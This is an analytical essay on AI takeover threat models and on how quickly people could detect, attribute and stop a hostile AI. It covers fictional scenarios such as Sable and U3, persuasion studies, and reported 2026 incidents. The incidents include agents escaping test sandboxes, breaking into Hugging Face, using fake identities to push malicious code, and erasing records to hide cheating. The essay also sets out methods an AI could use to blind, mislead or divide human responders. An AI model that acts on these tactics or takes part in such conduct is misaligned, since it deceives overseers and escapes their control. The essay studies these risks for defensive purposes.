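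At the current rate of research, titotal expects that such factories would take at least 60 years to develop, if they are possible at all. AI would speed up the work, but accurate simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and people still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why experiments failed. A robotic laboratory might avoid some of these delays, but it would have to be built first, without nanotechnology. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an AI system that tried to develop nanotechnology, if they looked for signs of it. *Grey goo is unlikely*, another technical critique, describes problems the finished machines would face. For example, machines made of rare materials might not have enough of them nearby to make copies, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

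Several readers replied that titotal had answered a different question. The post looks about a decade ahead and assumes no intelligence explosion, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with a system far more capable than any human researcher. One reader said that days or weeks of simulation would matter little to an undetected system that could wait, and that even months might be tolerable. Another thought that engineered organisms could do the same job without diamond. A third saw a circular problem, since the AI system might need far more computing power to invent nanotechnology and might need nanotechnology to get that computing power.

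Both sides can point to predictions that went wrong. An early version of Yudkowsky's scenario required the system to predict how proteins fold, and critics doubted that even a superintelligence could do this. He notes that they have raised this objection less often since the success of AlphaFold 2, an AI program that makes such predictions. titotal observes that enthusiasts have repeatedly expected nanotechnology too soon, and cites a 1999 estimate by Yudkowsky. AlphaFold's success is a reason to be wary of declaring a problem unsolvable, but the program learned from a large collection of protein structures that experimenters had already worked out, and no comparable collection exists for machines that have not been built.

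Readers also argued about what would follow if the example failed. One imagined a woman who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may still be right, but her listeners should be somewhat less convinced. Another answered that the real prediction was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one way to do it.

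Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a superintelligent system could find some weapon that strikes everyone without warning. They also think that, if such weapons are possible, there is a 50 percent chance that Yudkowsky's design is one of them. Learning that the design cannot work should lower the first figure to 33 percent. If they had given the design only a 10 percent chance, the first figure would fall to about 47 percent.

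People who always regarded the design as only an illustration therefore have little reason to change their minds if it fails, though they also never had much reason to count it as evidence. The design can serve as a lower bound only if it works. If it doesn't, the case for a sudden strike rests on the general claim that a far greater intelligence would find a way to carry one out.

Switching to another weapon would also leave a gap in the scenario, because the machines in Yudkowsky's example both kill people and give the AI system an industry that can run without human workers. An engineered disease might do the killing, but the AI system would still need a way to keep power stations running. The disease would also take time to spread and kill, giving people at least some opportunity to respond. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly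 argues that without nanotechnology, an AI system could still kill everyone, but would first have to take over a country and build robotic infrastructure there.

### An AI system that still needs people

AI Impacts bases its objection to Yudkowsky's picture on this dependence. If everyone died tomorrow, the power grid's machinery would gradually break, and nobody would make or fit replacement parts. An AI system's chips would last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever, with steps scattered around the world and only a few important companies at each. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore probably destroy itself too.

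A sufficiently intelligent system might work out how to do all these jobs, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be sure without trying, and that people would notice it making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Robots with hands as good as human ones would help, but most people already have such hands and still take a long time to learn a skilled trade. The system could also try to persuade or enslave skilled workers, but it would then need many people in many countries to cooperate, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few.

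The objection assumes a system with long-term goals, which would give it a reason to survive. AI Impacts accepts that a system might destroy humanity and itself together, but notes that one without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), described a more worrying case, in which a fairly weak system seizes enough computers, communications and power to cause a catastrophe and only later discovers that nobody is left to do the maintenance. Such a system's dependence on people would not protect them, because it would not notice the dependence in time.

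Other readers thought that AI Impacts had missed the point. One argued that a system that could kill everyone in an instant must already have made itself independent, since such a good planner would have planned for its own power supply. The same reader doubted that a system could go from barely improving itself to that position in a few days, but thought it possible in a year or two, especially if deceived people helped and the system could have a lot of computer hardware made for it. Another expected that the quickest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people alive to do the work, possibly for generations.

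The most useful reply came from a reader of AI Impacts' page, who argued that a power-seeking system obviously needs people for "more than zero days" and that the interesting question is how many more. The reader complained that AI Impacts had overlooked obvious partial solutions because it had not tried to solve the problem from the AI system's side.

Since chips last for years, an AI system with enough of them would not need to know how to make more before the strike. If it could keep the electricity on, it could learn afterwards, when nobody could interfere. It might also need far less than the present economy. A modest number of chips with their own solar panels, along with robots that could build more robots and salvage equipment from a deserted world, might be enough to start again.

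Even this smaller task requires reliable physical work without human help. METR's two-minute time horizon for making coffee suggests that models of late 2025 were far from capable of such work. Robots may improve quickly, but an AI system would have to show that they could do the work before relying on them for its survival.

MIRI expects that a superintelligent system would need people only for a "brief" period, if at all, because it could manipulate or pay them to help it build independent infrastructure, and because people will probably have already handed much of their own infrastructure to AI for profit. MIRI gives no figure, so "brief" could mean a few weeks or several years, which would greatly affect whether anyone could stop the system.

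### Why a longer preparation matters

Suppose an AI system's preparations have the same chance every month of producing a sign that people recognise as dangerous. The table uses made-up monthly chances to show how likely the preparations are to go unrecognised from start to finish.

| Chance of recognition each month | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 97 percent | 89 percent | 70 percent |
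| 5 percent | 86 percent | 54 percent | 16 percent |
| 10 percent | 73 percent | 28 percent | 2 percent |

If the chance of discovery were 5 percent a month, a system that needed three months would very probably stay hidden, while one that needed three years probably would not. The monthly chance would also tend to rise as the work moved from planning to building robots, factories and power supplies.

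To stop the attack, the company or government that noticed the signs would have to convince others and agree with them on what to cut off or seize, so coordination would matter again. At this stage, the AI system would still depend on electricity, chips and maintenance that people provide. Cutting power to data centres, one of the local measures that Vermeer left out of his study, might therefore work. If the system could quickly stop depending on people, they would have much less time to use any of these remedies.

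However, MIRI's expectation that people will hand over infrastructure for profit weakens the argument that a longer preparation is easier to detect. If companies are already building automated factories, an AI system may not have to build any in secret. It could encourage ordinary-looking investments and wait. Everyone would see the factories, but few would see them as a sign of danger, and the monthly chance of recognition could stay near 1 percent for years. Any warning would then have to come from other evidence, such as signs of the system's goals or hidden activities.

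### The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI system called Sable needs people for about three years. Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer and runs it secretly on about 2,000 chips. It cannot make itself much more intelligent without risking a change in its own goals, so it spends several months acquiring money, helpers and access to laboratories, and holding back rival AI projects. By then it could kill nearly everyone, but it does not because it "still needs humanity to keep the supply chain running".

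Instead, Sable arranges the release of an engineered disease that kills slowly enough to keep the economy going. The disease kills a tenth of the world's population within six months. The survivors rely on AI to design their treatments, and they fill the empty jobs with AI systems and robots. Later waves of illness kill more people as new robots become available to replace them. Three years after leaving its developer's laboratory, Sable learns how to improve itself while keeping its goals. It becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology within weeks, and then it no longer needs people.

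So the authors accept that a system like Sable could not kill everyone at the start, but they don't think every system would need three years. If Sable had found any of several plausible ways to improve itself, they write, the story would have skipped quickly to the end. They deliberately leave out powers that sceptical readers might dismiss as fantasy, and say that the only real prediction in the story is its ending. The three years are therefore not an estimate of how long a real system would depend on people.

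In the story, though, those years make it very important whether people understand what is happening. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's intrusions but blame foreign hackers, and people blame the disease on a researcher's reckless mistake. They then coordinate impressively, bringing out chips from every country to design treatments. But they are acting on a false account of events, and their effort gives Sable control of far more computing power and much more of the economy.

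If governments had recognised Sable's role when the disease appeared, they might have stopped the takeover by shutting down the chips and power it relied on, since robots could not yet run the supply chain. But they would have lost the AI-designed treatments when people most needed them. Sable could also have used the laboratories it controlled to kill nearly everyone, though it would have lost the workers it depended on. Recognising Sable's role could therefore have prevented the takeover and still left most people dead.

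## How an AI system could blind or divide the people responding

An AI system that could mislead people as thoroughly as Sable does would not need a weapon that wins immediately or the ability to act faster than people can respond.

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the US Marine Corps University Press, argues that when AI systems far beyond human ability fight a war, fracturing people's shared reality could be far more devastating than bombs and bullets. His opening scenario only partly supports this. An American system gains control of American defences by persuading the country's leaders that nothing else can stop the Chinese system. The two systems then destroy each other, along with almost all advanced technology, within hours, leaving people no time to coordinate once the fighting starts.

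In the earlier example, people take 3 days to detect an attack, 7 to attribute it, 2 to decide and 5 to act, for a total of 17 days. The exposed time is 20 days, so an AI system would have to delay them by more than 3 days to change the outcome. It could try to do so at any of the four stages.

### Hiding the signs

An AI system with access to monitoring computers could alter records or make instruments show normal readings while something was going wrong. If detection took 7 days instead of 3, the response would finish on day 21, one day late.

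An AI system might not need much skill to blind the people responding, because people miss a great deal even when nobody is hiding it. After several incidents in which AI models under test reached real systems, Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company had relied on an AI agent for the search and missed a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Nobody was looking for most of those months, and an early sign of a takeover could go unnoticed in the same way.

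The main protection is several independent ways of observing the same thing. An engineer standing next to a power station's turbine can tell when its readings are false, and a computer intrusion cannot erase the evidence of a hospital full of patients. But ten monitoring systems that run the same software may all fail together, and an AI system that watches other AI systems may share their weaknesses. Hiding the signs of an attack should therefore work best before it has physical effects, such as people falling ill or losing power.

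### Pointing investigators at the wrong party

Forged evidence can do far more harm than delaying people while they study it. Suppose it leads them to blame a foreign government. They complete their response on day 17, find that the attack has not stopped, and have to attribute it, decide and act again, which takes another 14 days. The effective response comes on day 31, and by then the mistaken one may have started a war. Even a forgery that convinces nobody could leave two plausible suspects, and the players in RAND's exercise found that an international response depends heavily on knowing who is responsible.

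Investigators can protect themselves by looking for evidence that reached them by separate routes. Suppose they think a foreign government is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and then receive three reports, each four times as likely to appear if the government is guilty. If the reports are independent, the odds of guilt rise to 64 to 1. If one forger wrote all three, the odds should rise to only about 4 to 1, but investigators who don't know about the forger will still put them at 64 to 1. An AI system therefore gains a lot by appearing to be several unrelated sources.

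A forgery also has to fit facts the forger may not know. An informant inside the accused government or an inspection on the ground could contradict it. The accused government can deny the charge over a hotline, but a denial alone proves little because a guilty government would deny it too. The accused government would have to offer something the accuser could check, such as access to a military site, and governments are reluctant to offer that to a rival in a crisis.

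### Stalling the decision

An AI system that can imitate voices and writing could send officials false orders or false reassurance. Officials can limit this by authenticating messages, which means confirming who sent them. For example, they can exchange secret codes or call the sender back on a number they already had. The codes won't help if the AI system has stolen them, and calling back won't help if it controls the telephone network.

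Meeting in person is much harder to fake, but it is slow. Suppose officials know that some messages are forged and start confirming every important one face to face. If the decision then takes six days instead of two, the response is a day late, even though nobody believed a forgery. Authentication helps most when people have set it up beforehand and trust it enough not to fall back on slower methods.

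Authenticating messages would not by itself stop an AI system from dividing the people responding, because authentication proves who sent a message but not that its contents are true. The system could also divide them without lying, by leaking accurate documents that show one ally planning to abandon another.

How much an AI system can achieve by dividing people depends on how many of them have to agree. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of stalling each of five parties. If all five must consent before anyone acts, the chance that at least one stalls is 83 percent. If any of them can act alone, the AI system has to stall all five, and its chance of doing so is about one in 400. This seems to favour giving many operators the authority to cut off a suspected system without asking, but that authority also increases the risk from false alarms. If the AI system has a 30 percent chance of tricking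 each party into shutting down something vital, then letting any of them act alone gives it an 83 percent chance of causing a shutdown.

### Cutting people off

People who have agreed on a plan still have to send instructions. An AI system could stop them by cutting communications, but they would easily notice the outage. If it cut communications at the start of the example, people would detect the attack immediately instead of after three days. The other stages take 14 days, so the outage would have to delay them by more than 6 days to make the response late. If the AI system waited until day 12, when people had decided what to do and were about to act, a delay of just over 3 days would be enough, but by then they might have arranged other ways to communicate.

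The AI system may need the same networks as the people responding. Copies of it in different places have to exchange information, and current agents do this over the public Internet. ITPro, citing Reuters, describes OpenAI agents that, against their instructions, left data for one another on ten websites. An Internet outage would have stopped these exchanges too.

A more capable system could build private links in advance or give each copy instructions it could follow alone. People can prepare in the same ways, with radios, couriers and standing orders in case they lose contact. The AI system could also leave the network running and block only certain messages. That would raise less alarm than a general outage but require much finer control, and senders who got no answer would eventually become suspicious.

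### Clymer's story

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) combines almost all of these kinds of interference. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and says his guesses about later events are probably far off.

An AI system called U3 secretly takes over the data centres of its developer, OpenEye, and then controls what the company's researchers see. It makes promising methods of reading its intentions look worthless and flawed ones look successful. In case anyone notices the intrusion, it prepares false evidence that an outside attacker corrupted U3. It then lets foreign intelligence services steal a copy of it, escapes onto the Internet and assembles hidden groups of computers around the world.

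An OpenEye whistleblower reaches the newspapers, but some readers dismiss the article as a conspiracy theory. Rival AI systems warn that OpenEye's lie detectors do not work, and one accuses U3 of being misaligned. The companies behind those systems would profit if OpenEye slowed down, so officials ignore the warnings without U3 having to fabricate a conflict of interest.

U3 then develops an engineered disease in laboratories whose staff think they are looking for medical treatments. It expects the world to fight back after a release, so it prepares a war between the United States and China. It feeds American intelligence a forged plan for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within three months, and it feeds Chinese leaders evidence that the United States will strike first at China's AI industry. The Chinese leaders believe this partly because American forces in the Pacific are growing and American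 munitions factories are speeding up. Both developments are real, but the forged invasion plan presumably helped cause them, so much of what the leaders take as independent confirmation goes back to U3.

U3 then calls an American warship, imitating a commander's voice, and orders a strike on a Chinese base. The officer checks the authentication codes, which match. The strike surprises the president, who does not want to admit a mistake to voters and thinks war was coming anyway. Congress authorises the use of force despite confusion and suspicion about how the strike happened. Asking the real commander directly might have exposed the forgery, but by this point China has sunk the ship and American leaders have their own reasons not to investigate closely.

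Within two weeks, both countries have used most of their long-range conventional missiles. U3 had hoped for a full nuclear war, but national security officials find the war's origins suspicious, and the fighting does not escalate to that point. U3 then releases the disease in cities around the world. The two governments arrange an emergency treaty against the pandemic and "possibly whoever (or whatever) is behind it".

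As the economy collapses, U3 starts up industrial bases it has hidden on every major continent, staffed by criminals and cult members it protected from the disease. With a fifth of humanity dead, it reveals itself and offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders. Some governments refuse, the United States and China ignore the offer, and Russia accepts. American and Chinese forces fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and use their few remaining conventional missiles against U3's bases, many of which are decoys. U3 disables satellites, confuses spies and builds weapons faster than its enemies can replace theirs. About 3 percent of humanity survives.

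### Whether U3 needed the war

Clymer writes that U3 "expects to prevail" even if the world's armed forces are intact, but starts the war because it would rather not take the chance. The war is therefore helpful but not necessary in his story. This reasoning is plausible for a system that gets only one attempt. If U3 had a 90 percent chance of winning without the war and a 97 percent chance with it, provided the plot stayed secret, the war would cut its risk of failure by more than two thirds. But if exposure meant defeat, starting the war would improve U3's overall odds only if the chance of exposure was below about 7 percent. The officials' suspicions suggest that this chance could easily have been higher.

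However, U3's confidence is Clymer's assumption, and he describes only the scenario in which the war happens. Even without the war, that scenario would include a lot of other interference, such as the misled researchers, the decoys and the disabled satellites. A system that could win without setting two governments against each other might still lose if people could see where its real bases were.

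As the story goes on, U3's success depends much less on what people know or agree on. When U3 first takes over OpenEye's data centres, it estimates that people would need nearly six months to remove it, but it would struggle to expand further if OpenEye discovered the betrayal. If everyone with the power to act had agreed on what to do then, they could probably have stopped it. Once the disease is ready, the same agreement might have won the war against U3's bases but still not saved most people, because only U3 has a vaccine.

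The treaty shows that U3 cannot keep the governments apart for long, but two weeks of fighting are enough to empty their stocks of missiles. In the terms that Adams and colleagues use for guard forces, the war differs from a delay because it makes neutralization less likely. Even if the responders unite, they have too little left to fight with.

The two governments reached the treaty only after they had fired their missiles and the disease had spread, so its failure does not show that coordination between governments is useless against such a system. If they had reached it before the war, they would have had full arsenals to use on the bases, and perhaps enough trust to compare the intelligence each had received about the other. In a fast attack, a treaty made in response to visible harm will often come too late, even if the same treaty would have changed the result a month earlier.

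U3's offers of vaccines in exchange for surrender divide governments without deceiving them. The vaccines work, and Russian officials confirm this by testing samples. Better authentication or a meeting in person would only make the offer more convincing. Governments could promise one another in advance not to surrender separately, but a leader who expected half the population to be dead in two weeks might break the promise. Another source of vaccines would protect governments better than a promise, because U3 would then have less to offer.

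One reader of the story objected that an extreme disease appearing from nowhere would make everyone suspect AI, and that an enraged public would destroy it. In Clymer's story, people do half-suspect AI, but they cannot find U3's real bases quickly enough. Others object that the story has too many steps to be likely. Whether or not they are right, it requires a system that can forge intelligence well enough to deceive two great powers and impersonate a military commander. Current systems offer some evidence about much simpler versions of those abilities.

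### An agent with false identities

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks that it uses to test cybersecurity skills, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the models Internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent.

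That agent was assigned a challenge inside the simulated network. It tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code is public and to which strangers can propose changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who approve such changes, and invented several identities to press one of them into accepting its code. The Record, a news site, reports that the agent posted endorsements from its fake accounts and timed them to look like independent feedback.

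The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment. After a user exposed it publicly, the agent rewrote the record of its changes, claimed that the malicious part was an accident and arranged more fake endorsements. AISI found no resulting harm, but it thought that several cases came close and that harm was avoided because people were vigilant, with no technical barrier in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

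AISI's own response shows how much the four stages can differ in length. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. These came from the agent's attempt to get around restrictions on the website it was using. AISI was able to stop every run within about an hour of the alert because the agents were running on its own machines. A government could not act so quickly against an AI with copies on thousands of other people's computers.

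The agent may have thought the whole exercise was a simulation. AISI could not rule this out in August, but its October follow-up made it a weaker excuse. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes how researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, and it justified itself by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated.

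The result seems to depend heavily on the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. However, AISI found similar unauthorised behaviour by other models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a range of similar scenarios. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the incident immediately, but The Indian Express also reports that the company admitted one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. If such reasoning can mislead a monitor unintentionally, a system that intended to deceive might delay detection considerably.

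An AI system can also pressure people openly. Anthropic (2026) recounts a separate incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind.

The software maintainer could safely refuse, which left the software as it was, and could take as long as necessary to decide. A head of government who receives a report of an imminent attack may have no safe choice and very little time. But an impostor would have much more trouble entering a government's secure channels than opening an account on a public website, which anyone can do.

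Repeated attempts would also help an attacker less against governments than against maintainers. If only 1 percent of maintainers gave in, a system that approached 300 of them would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and for many purposes one success would be enough. To set two governments against each other, the system would have to deceive a few particular people, and one failure could warn the rest.

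### Whether AI can out-argue people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first released in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

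The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives. The tournament winners in the table were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed at the same task. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
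|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead disappeared. It had been writing 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

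The advantage seems to come largely from how many factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the claims were false. This would help a system that wanted to spread a false account of an attack.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with an AI model raised donations by about 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for years. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, although very little money was at stake.

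Dividing governments would be much harder. These participants were volunteers talking to strangers, whereas officials in a crisis talk to colleagues they have known for years, and others in the room can dispute what is said. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already trusts, and that authentication may stop an AI from reaching its targets. Face-to-face contact could also remove the advantage if it limited the AI to a human pace, though they did not test speech. A shift of 13 points in the average opinion of a policy is also much smaller than the change needed to turn an ally into an enemy. A shift of that size might matter most when officials were already close to evenly divided.

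The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. An AI system trying to build distrust between two countries over a year would probably have to keep renewing it. In a fast takeover, it might need officials to believe something for only a few days, and the study did not measure how much of the effect remained at that point.

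## How quickly people respond when nobody interferes

Some people think a fast attacker could ignore human coordination because firms and governments are slow to agree. If their response would be late anyway, an AI system would gain little by misleading or dividing them. The best evidence on this comes from cases in which nobody deliberately delayed the responders. In some cases, officials talked through a hypothetical attack. In others, from 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without permission.

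### An attack with several suspects

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times in 2025, for two hours each time, and published the results that October. Of the 50 players in all, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis.

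In the first half, the players learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and that 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

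The response that players favoured depended on whom they blamed, as RAND reports:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

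The players thought these responses were incompatible, and this is the exercise's main finding. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation against an AI system. An untraced attack is enough to force officials to choose between the two, even if nobody forges evidence. A wrong choice could also be hard to reverse, since a Chinese government that had spent a week facing an American mobilisation might not believe a sudden request for help.

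The players also leaned towards more aggressive responses because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. China was among the suspects, so an AI system might benefit from a war it had done nothing to provoke.

But some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A response to a rogue AI would probably begin with the same steps. A government that could take them while it spent a week identifying the attacker would therefore not lose the whole week.

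In every run, the players doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and they thought the government's present ability was poor. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players thought off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, in case the agents already controlled the software.

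### What the exercises could not measure

RAND chose the one-week gap between the attack and its attribution when it wrote the scenario, and real investigators might need a day or several months. The players made their recommendations within two hours because the session lasted two hours, and nobody had to carry them out. The exercise therefore doesn't show how long any stage of a real response would take.

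The exercise also shows little about whether a response would work. By the second half, many players thought stopping the agents might be nearly impossible, but this was largely because the scenario had already spread the agents around the world. RAND's analysts drew their conclusions from discussion notes and changed the scenario slightly between runs.

RAND had the more modest aim of finding out which judgments a response would depend on and what officials would wish they had prepared. The exercise is fairly convincing for that purpose, because people with relevant experience kept returning to the question of who was responsible. RAND suggests that future runs might let players attribute the attack quickly or give them better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster attribution changes what officials choose, but not how fast they could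 act.

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, published in April 2026, used the same format, with ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants said they most needed better biological surveillance and early warning.

The difference probably reflects the kind of attack. The crashes and power failures in Robot Insurgency were obvious, so the hard part was finding out who had caused them. The first cases of a new disease can look like ordinary illness, so officials might lose most of their time before they knew anything was wrong. Preparing only to trace cyberattacks quickly would do little to speed up a government's response to a virus.

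### The attack on Hugging Face

Real incidents can provide the timings that exercises leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including a research model it did not intend to release, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the Internet. Agents running on these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their tests. In its August 2026 report, METR counted about 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board to communicate, about 700 of which joined the attack.

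According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and by the early hours of Monday 13 July they were copying its private source code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The accounts differ slightly, since OpenAI dates the last activity at Hugging Face to 13 July. By any of them, the break-in lasted only a few days.

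Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous AI system was attacking it, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that its investigators first turned to leading AI models for help, but the models' safeguards, rather than anything the attacker did, blocked work on malicious software. The investigators then switched to GLM, a Chinese model.

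On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this contact a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. The next day, it found Hugging Face passwords and access codes among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

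It therefore took nine days from the first break-in to identify the agents, even though both companies were willing to share what they knew. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The two sides would probably have shared evidence less readily in that case, so attribution could have taken much longer even though it would have mattered more.

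### Where the time went

OpenAI could have discovered the problem much earlier. The table uses the dates in its report.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Agents first reach the Internet through a flaw (26 May) to the lasting shutdown of the tests (19 July) | 54 days |
| First security alert that staff linked to the tests (27 June) to the lasting shutdown | 22 days |
| First break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) to identification of the agents (20 July) | 9 days |
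| Alert on 19 July to the start of the lasting shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert on 19 July to the end of all training and use of the main model (25 July) | 6 days |

The 54 days are how long OpenAI took to act decisively on a kind of behaviour that some of its staff had already noticed. They are not the length of a single attack, because different models were involved at different times. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the Internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them.

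After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, responders found that the agents had taken control of a piece of shared software. OpenAI took the software offline and repaired it, but the leaders of the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the Internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

People had seen trouble at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face began, and they underestimated it each time. Somani and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure a year earlier, when they found no clear thresholds for an emergency response. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

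The agents did interfere a little. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the tests' graders. This interference explains little of the delay, because staff had enough evidence to investigate each time.

OpenAI responded faster once it treated the problem as serious, but the agents moved faster than it did. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. A system that wanted to keep responders from seeing what was happening might have used those credentials. Three minutes before the shutdowns began, an agent completed the test it had originally been given.

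In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the models had used for messages. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. It then found one more version from the same family, which was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI took ten days to switch off this family of models, which ran on computers it controlled.

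AISI's incident that same month was also discovered slowly and then shut down quickly. In a third, much longer case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September. Those 84 days include any time OpenAI spent deciding whom to tell, so they don't measure how long it took to notice.

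Most of the detailed times for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis so cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the signals it missed in May and June, or of its response after 19 July. Much of that account embarrasses the company, which makes it somewhat more believable.

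### Whether people would be faster in an emergency

None of these incidents was an attempted takeover. OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on finding answers to their test. According to an account that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they reached at Hugging Face was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. People who think a program is cheating in a test will act with less urgency than people who learn that 26 others have died.

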